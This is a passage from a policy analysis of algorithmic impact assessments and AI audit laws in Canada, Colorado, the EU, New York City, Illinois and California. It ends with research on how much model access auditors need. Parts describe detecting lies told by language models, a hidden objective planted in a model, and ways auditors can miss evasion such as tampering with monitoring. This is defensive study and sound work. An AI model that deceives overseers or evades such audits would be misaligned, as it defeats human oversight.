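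The government's own reviews identify some of these gaps. People consulted for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* asked for open data on compliance and ways for the public to take part. The next review, in 2024–25, still listed monitoring of the policy as something to fix. In June 2025 the government added more detailed questions about systems and their effects, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Consultation used to be worth 2 of 46 mitigation points and is now worth up to 10 of 77, but a department can still skip it and lose only the points.

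### Colorado's act, which never took effect

Colorado tried to extend the same kind of scheme to private companies. Its AI Act of 2024 aimed to prevent discrimination by systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, and legal or government services.

Developers had to tell deployers what a system was for, what data had trained it, and what its limits and foreseeable risks were. They also had to publish a statement of the high-risk systems they offered. If they learned that a system had probably discriminated, they had 90 days to warn the attorney general and the deployers they knew of. Deployers had to assess each system every year and tell people when they used one. They had to give reasons to anyone they turned down, and that person could correct wrong data and appeal. Penalties could reach $20,000 per violation.

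Deployers would have kept the assessments themselves, and the attorney general could have demanded them. So even the most ambitious version of the act would have given the public far less to read than Canada does.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act in May 2024, though he said he was worried about its effect on the industry. Attempts to narrow it failed in 2025, and legislators agreed only to delay its start from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued, arguing among other things that the act violated the First Amendment. (A government that orders its own agencies to write assessments, as Canada does, doesn't face this objection.) On 14 May, weeks before the act was due to take effect, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

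Neither the Colorado AI Act nor its replacement is in force as of early December 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). When an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision, the replacement still requires notice and documentation, and it gives consumers certain rights. The attorney general must write detailed disclosure rules by 1 January. But the replacement drops the duty to conduct impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

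That is a bigger loss than it may look. Under the new law, a woman who is refused a flat might learn why, but she cannot see whether the software refuses mothers more often than other applicants. To find that out, someone has to examine the decisions together, in an impact assessment or a numerical bias test like the one New York City requires for hiring software.

### What would it have cost?

Critics said Colorado's 2024 act was too broad, burdened businesses that adopt AI and left it unclear how to comply (Byte Back, 2026). Business groups said it would hit start-ups and small firms hardest and drive companies out of the state. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that it is not always possible to pinpoint what made a system discriminate or who was responsible, and preferred to strengthen existing civil rights law.

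Supporters, including Consumer Reports and the AFL-CIO union federation, replied that industry groups had misdescribed the act. They also wanted it to require independent audits. The act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the assessments, provided they used the system as intended, did not train it on their own data and passed on any assessment the developer had made. A 30-person lender that bought a scoring tool would have qualified unless it had tuned the tool on its own loan records.

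Reliable figures on compliance costs are scarce because no company ever had to comply with Colorado's act. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the AI Act's proposed requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4% of its value, plus €3,000–7,500 to verify compliance. These estimates cover much more than an impact assessment and are based on a draft of the law, but they suggest that paperwork alone would rarely put a company out of business. A fixed cost is still a greater burden for a small firm, which may help explain why IBM and Microsoft broadly favoured Colorado's act while local business groups opposed it.

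Uncertainty seems a better reason for complaint, since a company that does not know what a regulator will accept has to pay lawyers to guess. A standard form like Canada's would have removed much of that uncertainty. Sharing assessments would also cut costs. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reports that Dutch public bodies that tested a human rights assessment for algorithms recommended that municipalities using the same algorithm coordinate their assessments.

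### Europe's fundamental-rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act falls between the Canadian and Colorado models in scope. It applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk systems, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover a private employer that screens job applicants with AI, as Colorado's act would have.

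Before first use, the deployer must describe how it will use the system and how often, which groups the system may affect, and the specific risks to them. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. The deployer sends the results to a national regulator. Public bodies must also put a summary in an EU database, where the parts covering policing and migration are closed to the public. The Act's preamble suggests consulting affected groups but does not require it.

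Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, but in May the EU's institutions agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The new date for the systems Article 27 covers is 2 December 2027. Canada therefore remains the only one of the three with assessments that anyone can read and criticise.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that impact assessments should make companies think about harm while they can still change the design, and should leave a record that policymakers can learn from. Both purposes require information from the company, because only it knows which designs it considered and what its tests found. They also require information from people outside the company, who know far more about what a wrong decision does to a tenant or a patient.

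A regulator depends on the company's cooperation because it cannot easily tell whether an assessment left out an awkward test. Selbst expected that fear of lawsuits and the pursuit of profit would weaken the first purpose. He was more hopeful about the second, since regulators can learn something even from incomplete records, and the habit of documenting work may spread among engineers.

Canada's experience is some evidence against that hope. Its departments produced only 22 assessments in about five years, even though they have no profits to protect. Goodwill probably isn't enough without a deadline and a public list of those who miss it.

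*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that somebody has to decide which harms count as an "impact" and how to measure them, and that organisations tend to pick measures they can manage. This problem would remain even if every company were candid. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition system whose accuracy must not differ by more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. A system can meet that standard and still misidentify the same woman repeatedly, and the figure does not include her distress or lost income.

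Staff at Canada's Treasury Board made these choices. In the current tool, questions about data are worth 55 points and questions about impact are worth 52. Metcalf and colleagues want measures that are as close as possible to the harm itself, and want the people who would suffer that harm to help choose the measures.

Involving affected people takes time and money. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California, during which a front-page newspaper story revealed the pilot to the public. The paper asks who pays for such work and what an organisation does with the findings. Participation can also be a formality, with the loudest groups invited and then ignored. Environmental law has a partial remedy that AI laws could copy, which is to publish the draft assessment and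 answer objections in writing. This gives nobody a veto, but it would make it harder for a department to answer a question about people's pay by writing about cost savings.

### A model with thousands of uses

All these schemes depend on someone being able to name the decision a system will make or support, which the developer of a general-purpose model cannot do. Canada's broadcasting and telecoms regulator built a chatbot called CANChat on language models, and several other departments already have adapted versions, according to Das and colleagues. CANChat may need no assessment as a writing aid, but it arguably does if an officer uses the same software to summarise an applicant's file before ruling on it.

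Asking the developer to assess every use would produce a very long document full of guesses. Leaving every assessment to deployers is no better, because a housing office, for example, cannot test a frontier model for bias in 20 languages and does not know what the developer's tests found.

Under environmental law, American agencies can write one broad impact statement for a whole programme and shorter ones for each site. An AI developer could likewise publish one assessment of its model, covering known weaknesses, uses it advises against and the groups for whom the model performs worse. This would be separate from the catastrophic-risk assessments that SB 53 already requires of the largest developers. Each deployer would then add the details specific to its own decision. Colorado's 2024 act divided the work in roughly this way.

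A developer that runs its model as an online service can estimate what people use it for, so its part of the assessment need not rely entirely on prediction. It could be required to assess the most common uses and those with the most at stake, such as medical advice or decisions about benefits, and to update the assessment as those uses change. Developers see much less of how people use a model whose parameters anyone can download, and the deployer may be the only one who knows about a particular use.

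## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires measured results, unlike Canada's impact assessments, which mostly record what officials expect a system to do. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to choose among job applicants have had to hire an auditor to compare how the software treats men and women and people of different races. They must then publish the figures. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial software.

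### Which employers the law covers

The law covers jobs based in the city, including remote jobs that report to an office there. It applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give applicants a score, classification or recommendation. But the software must also "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, counts only three situations:

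- the employer relies on the software's output alone
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other factor
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion it reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement

The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight. An employer that used the same product but gave the score slightly more weight would have to publish an audit.

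A covered employer must commission an annual audit from someone with no financial stake in the employer or the tool, and post a summary on its website. It must also tell applicants about the software ten business days in advance, as *Pramana* (2026) notes, and describe which qualifications and characteristics the software assesses. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer must provide one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

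Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, based on a single violation fined at the top rate every day.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. Selection may mean only that an applicant moves on to the next stage.

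selection rate = applicants selected from a group ÷ all applicants from that group

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply, and the software selects 60 men and 30 women. The selection rate is 60 ÷ 200 = 0.30 for men and 30 ÷ 150 = 0.20 for women. The women's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67, and the men's is 1. The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial or ethnic category and for each combination of race and sex.

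Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. In the example, the software would have had to select 36 women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish its ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software. The employer would still have to obey other discrimination laws, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure against it in court.

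Some software gives every applicant a score without selecting anyone. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in their paper *Local Law 144* that neither method reliably detects bias, because each ignores most of the distribution of scores. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the shares are equal and the impact ratio is 1. But the 20 highest scorers could all be men, and an employer that interviewed only those 20 would see no women.

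### What the ratio leaves out

A program that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1, given enough applicants. A ratio close to 1 therefore does not show that the software can identify people who would do the job well. The ratio also excludes anyone who didn't apply, perhaps because they never saw the advertisement.

The audit does not have to cover age or disability. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit by race and sex alone could have missed this. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on a few applicants can be unreliable. But Wright and colleagues found that most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

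Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 83% were missing such information for some applicants. To show how much this could matter, they calculated the lowest and highest selection rate each group could have had. If *x* applicants are missing the information, the limits for a group are:

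lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + *x*)

highest rate = (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

Suppose another 50 people in the earlier example did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 30 ÷ 200, or 0.15, and their impact ratio would drop from 0.67 to 0.50. If the software selected all 50 instead, their rate would be 80 ÷ 200, or 0.40, and their ratio would rise to 1.33.

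By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. This is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%. Still, a published ratio of 0.85 is not very reassuring if half the applicants are missing from the calculation.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

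In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants, as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audits (5%) and 13 notices (3%). The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

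These figures are not a compliance rate, mainly because an employer with no audit on its website may be obeying the law. It may not use such software, or may not rely on it enough for the law to apply. Others may have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or may be breaking the law. In addition, the sample consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices sent by email because they did not submit applications.

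Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a breach, because employers decide whether the law covers them and do not have to explain the decision. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them, which the researchers could not check.

Few audits appeared later either. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although by one industry estimate more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, but it seems very unlikely that so few large employers give a score decisive weight.

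Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, because posting a ratio below 0.8 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements. Yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

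The results look worse for employers in the later collection, where 53% of the audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8. The difference is partly because each audit reports many ratios and is counted if any one of them is below 0.8. Some employers do seem to publish unfavourable findings, but the unpublished audits could be worse.

### Auditors who could not get the data

Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor, which may hold the data an auditor needs. Local Law 144 puts duties only on employers and employment agencies, partly because the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere.

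For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the law's first months. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to press it aggressively for data. Others ran into confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and believed that this made bias impossible. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is, although the rules forbid such guesses.

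The rules also leave auditors a lot of discretion. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees disagreed about what independence requires. Some advised clients on fixing their software as well as auditing it, while others thought an auditor should never give advice. In some early audits, the auditor was another department of the same employer. Illinois will face the same question about independence when it requires audits of frontier developers.

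When an employer has too little data of its own, it can use an audit based on several employers' data. This helps small firms, but two employers may set different pass marks for the same software, and readers cannot tell from a pooled ratio which of them rejects more women. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. An auditor may also use artificial test data if there are too few real applicants for a meaningful result. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores did not measure how the software treats people.

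### An agency that waited for complaints

The city has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the department had received no complaints by September 2024. A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two in two years. Applicants who are rejected or get no reply seldom know that software scored them. Even those who know cannot see how much weight the employer gave the score, which determines whether the law applies.

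Even a determined applicant might not have reached the right office. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits.)

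The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they used. The department had taken the companies from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it could not have caught an employer that hid its audit or never commissioned one.

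The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. That lack of evidence means little, because few people are able to complain and a missing audit does not prove a violation. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

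The city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask its technology office for help. But it refused to look into why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential problems the Comptroller had found.

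Enforcement may become tougher under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given more money and staff to the department, which now has a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list the automated tools they use in hiring. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in his AI strategy. However, much of the department's recent work concerns prices and subscriptions, and no fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public.

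### Scope, inspections and vendors

More staff would help the city handle complaints, but it would still have no list of employers to inspect. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result. This would end most arguments about which systems the law covers, but it would also remove an employer's incentive to rely less on software. A milder remedy would let employers claim an exemption if they file a signed statement naming the software and explaining how they use it. Officials could then check a sample of these statements, and a false one would itself be a violation.

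Gerchick and colleagues propose a public register to which employers would have to submit every audit in a standard format. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier figures. A standard format would also expose mistakes. Under the law's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors chose a different comparison group.

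Access to data is harder for a city to fix. The law forbids employers to use a covered tool without an audit, so an employer can threaten to drop a vendor that refuses to cooperate, but a small employer has little bargaining power. A state or federal law could impose duties on vendors directly, as Colorado's abandoned act would have done.

Even with better inspection, employers would still fear that publishing an audit could lead to lawsuits. Wright and colleagues note that the law has no "safe harbor", a legal protection for employers that publish honestly. A safe harbor that blocked all lawsuits would be unfair to applicants who suffered discrimination. Legislators could instead raise the fine for hiding an audit until it costs employers more than publishing a bad result.

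### The case for a first attempt

An auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed defended the law as "the first pancake", which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better. Some evidence supports this view. By November 2024, 11 organisations had produced audits under the law, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) had turned the law's requirements into criteria that auditors can check. Gerchick and colleagues could find the law's faults partly because employers had published enough figures to compare.

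*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a way to examine individual decisions alongside the impact ratios that New York requires. Such a test could help a rejected applicant more than a group average does. However, its alarm threshold worked poorly when applied to different data.

The audits may also have changed some employers' practices. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had prompted clients to keep better records and discuss how they used AI. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. Whether its applicants are better off depends on how fairly its recruiters choose, and no law requires the employer to publish an impact ratio for the recruiters' decisions.

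## Annual safety audits under Illinois's SB 315

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Most of it follows SB 53, California's law on published safety frameworks. The yearly audit is the main addition, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. The audit checks whether a developer followed its own procedures and met its disclosure duties, not whether its models are safe.

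Illinois should have little trouble identifying the developers its law covers, unlike New York City, which never knew which employers its audit law covered. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's thresholds for computation and revenue. From 1 January 2027, each large developer must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. There are so few frontier developers that people would quickly notice if one were missing from the list.

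### What the auditor sees and what the public sees

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

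The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor with little evidence to support a critical finding if the developer disputes it.

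The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties
- any material departures from them, the reasons, and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority
- who carried out the audit, and any conflicts of interest they had
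- the methods used and the kinds of information examined
- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, on much the same grounds that California allows.

State officials can request access to the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. The Act gives them no clear right to an unredacted copy, though its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, because it exempts any such copy in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. Officials may therefore know less about a developer than the auditor it hired does.

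The auditor can limit excessive redaction to some extent. The Act allows only necessary redactions, and the auditor sees the full framework and transparency reports, so it can report a developer that redacted too much from them. But the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished, so only the following year's auditor could catch excessive redactions in that report.

### An audit of promises

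Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test how much each new model helps with biological weapons and to delay any model that scores above 60%. If the auditor finds that the company ran the test, the model scored 55% and the right manager approved the release, the company has complied. The auditor doesn't have to ask whether the test was hard enough or whether 60% was a sensible limit, so a rival that set its limit at 90% could also pass.

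Even so, an audit of whether OpenAI kept its promises could have helped settle the dispute over whether it released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. An auditor could have read the internal records and reported whether the company's experts had judged the model incapable of long-range autonomy before releasing it. The public might have had to wait a year for the answer, but it would have come from a third party.

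The audit may sometimes come closer to assessing safety itself. It covers every duty in Section 10 of the Act, including the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that a model poses little danger, an auditor could reasonably ask what evidence the developer had, but a cautious auditor might only confirm that someone signed the announcement. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor need not check whether the developer reported them all.

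The law does not penalize a developer for an unfavorable audit, but the audit may give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its framework. A developer that breaks its framework or skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, six months before Pritzker signed SB 315, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a much deeper kind of audit. Auditors would judge a company's systems and practices against industry standards and regulations as well as the company's own policies. They would also examine the company as a whole, because an audit might correctly find that a popular chatbot is well controlled and still mislead readers if the company uses a more dangerous model internally.

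Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which indicate how confident an auditor is and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through an interface for sending queries, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
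| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, any decision and any relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware and tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that no expert has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

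They recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought auditors could already work at the first level and would be ready for the second by mid-2026. They expected the third and fourth to be possible in 2027 at the earliest, and only with heavy investment.

SB 315 does not specify an audit level. Its auditor may read more internal documents than a first-level auditor would, but the Act does not require anyone to test a model. Two auditors could both report substantial compliance after doing very different amounts of work, and a reader would have to infer the difference from their descriptions of their methods. Legislators could easily fix this by requiring each report to state what the auditor checked directly and what it accepted from the company without checking.

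The paper acknowledges that the cost estimates are very uncertain, but expense does not seem a strong objection to second-level audits. A $1 million audit would be a small expense for a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the level at which SB 315 applies. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, so a company that skipped such an audit might pay no more than the audit would have cost.

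Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, so they may benefit if demand grows. Their criticism of short, narrow audits is still persuasive because they describe specific ways such audits can go wrong. For example, a developer might loosen a filter the week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when a system changes materially. An annual audit is better suited to Illinois's narrower purpose, since a company's chain of command and approval process change less often than its models.

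### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under SB 315, the developer chooses its auditor. The law bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor may still expect a lenient report to bring more work. The social media platform X, which is audited under the EU's Digital Services Act, changed auditors after a critical report. Accounting rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues warn that specialist AI auditors may find it difficult to stay below that limit because there are only a handful of frontier developers to audit.

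The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the regulator. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average, less than proper sampling and analysis usually cost, which suggests that auditors often skipped some samples.

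Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to new rules:

1. The researchers, rather than the plant, chose the auditor, at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
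3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also had readings from some of the other plants checked without warning the auditors. Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when 59% actually did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

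About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules emitted on average 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary between plants). The dirtiest plants reduced their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no risk of a second measurement could take the money without auditing more accurately. An auditor who faced such checks but still depended on the plant for work would have a reason to stay lenient.

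The experiment is strong evidence against letting companies choose their auditors, but Illinois could not copy it exactly. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney's emissions again a week later, but whether a developer followed an ambiguous safety framework is partly a matter of judgement, so two honest auditors might disagree. A second auditor could still repeat a sample of the model tests or reread a sample of the decision records.

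SB 315 already charges large developers a share of the state's costs of administering the Act, so legislators could pay for state-selected auditors simply by extending that fee. Developers might object that an auditor who works for several of them could leak secrets from one to another, but that risk also exists when companies choose the same auditor themselves.

### California's register of auditors

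California has started by establishing a framework for third-party AI auditors rather than by requiring audits. Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

The first, SB 813, creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. According to the statutory text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 what expertise and independence these auditors need and under what conditions it will suspend them. The auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess if the fees do not depend on the outcome. Each must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

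SB 813 does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. A developer might hire one voluntarily to protect itself in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the identified standards counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of whether a company's internal controls for AI meet state law must register. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements.

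As the bill went through the legislature, its restrictions on auditors taking jobs with the developers they audit became weaker. Earlier versions would have barred an auditor from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The official summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore give a developer a favourable report and apply for a job there soon afterwards, unless the broader rule against conflicts of interest prevents it.

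OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit, but trade associations opposed both California bills. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked agreed procedures, professional rules and enough auditors. They wanted certified auditors who would face legal consequences for misconduct. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) says this shortage of standards may explain why legislators removed audit requirements from several earlier bills, including SB 53.

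The objection fairly describes the profession, but it is a better argument for AB 1405 than for doing nothing, because a register with rules and penalties addresses much of what the associations said was missing. Waiting for the profession to mature is also unlikely to work, because few firms will train auditors before anyone has to hire them.

The chamber had a better argument against an early version of SB 813, which would have had a seven-member commission write safety standards for AI in every industry. No seven people could know enough about hospitals, banks and power stations to do that well. The final law drops the commission and has the agency consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. These groups bring in more expertise, but they also give the industry a say in the criteria for its own auditors.

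Illinois cannot rely on California's register at first, because Illinois's audits begin a year before the register has to open. Virginia may eventually license AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has ordered a study of how to do this, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

### How much of a model must an auditor see?

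SB 315 entitles an auditor to "reasonably necessary" materials but does not specify whether these include the model's internal workings. A developer can give an auditor "black-box" access, which lets the auditor send the model inputs and read its outputs, or deeper access to the calculations in between. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. In a later experiment, which Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's parameters and training data uncovered an objective that researchers had hidden in the model, while a team that could only query the model did not find it.

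Companies resist deeper access because it may expose trade secrets or personal data. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They varied the probe's size, how much of the target model it could access and how many queries it could make, and measured how well it performed three tasks.

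The first was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, much as New York's hiring audits do. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with varying degrees of bias. When the probe was reasonably large, more queries reduced the estimate's average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because bias of this kind is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them.

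The second job was to catch a developer that cheats by giving the auditor the model's response to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 small models and scored the probe from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). A probe that saw only the model's final answers scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had, because each false response was a plausible answer. Deeper access raised the score by about 0.19 on average.

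The probe's third job was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 examples but no access to the models' internal layers, it scored 0.90 on the same scale. With access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92 using only 100 examples and 0.98 using all 3,000. Access to more layers improved the score very little for most of the models.

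Casper and colleagues therefore seem right about audits that look for deception, but less so about audits that measure bias. A law could set an auditor's access according to what the auditor has to find out. If a developer refused to reveal a model's internal workings, free computing and thousands more queries might be a reasonable substitute in a bias audit, but not where the auditor suspected the developer of swapping the answers.

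These results are a rough guide at best to auditing a frontier model. The first two experiments used models with only five inputs each, so they cannot show whether an auditor could detect a swapped response from a system with billions of parameters. The third used much larger language models, but the researchers trained the probe on lies that the models had been instructed to tell. On other kinds of lies, the probe's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind it did no better than guessing for two of the models. Training on more of the instructed lies often made the probe worse at detecting other kinds, perhaps because it learned details specific to the instructed ones.

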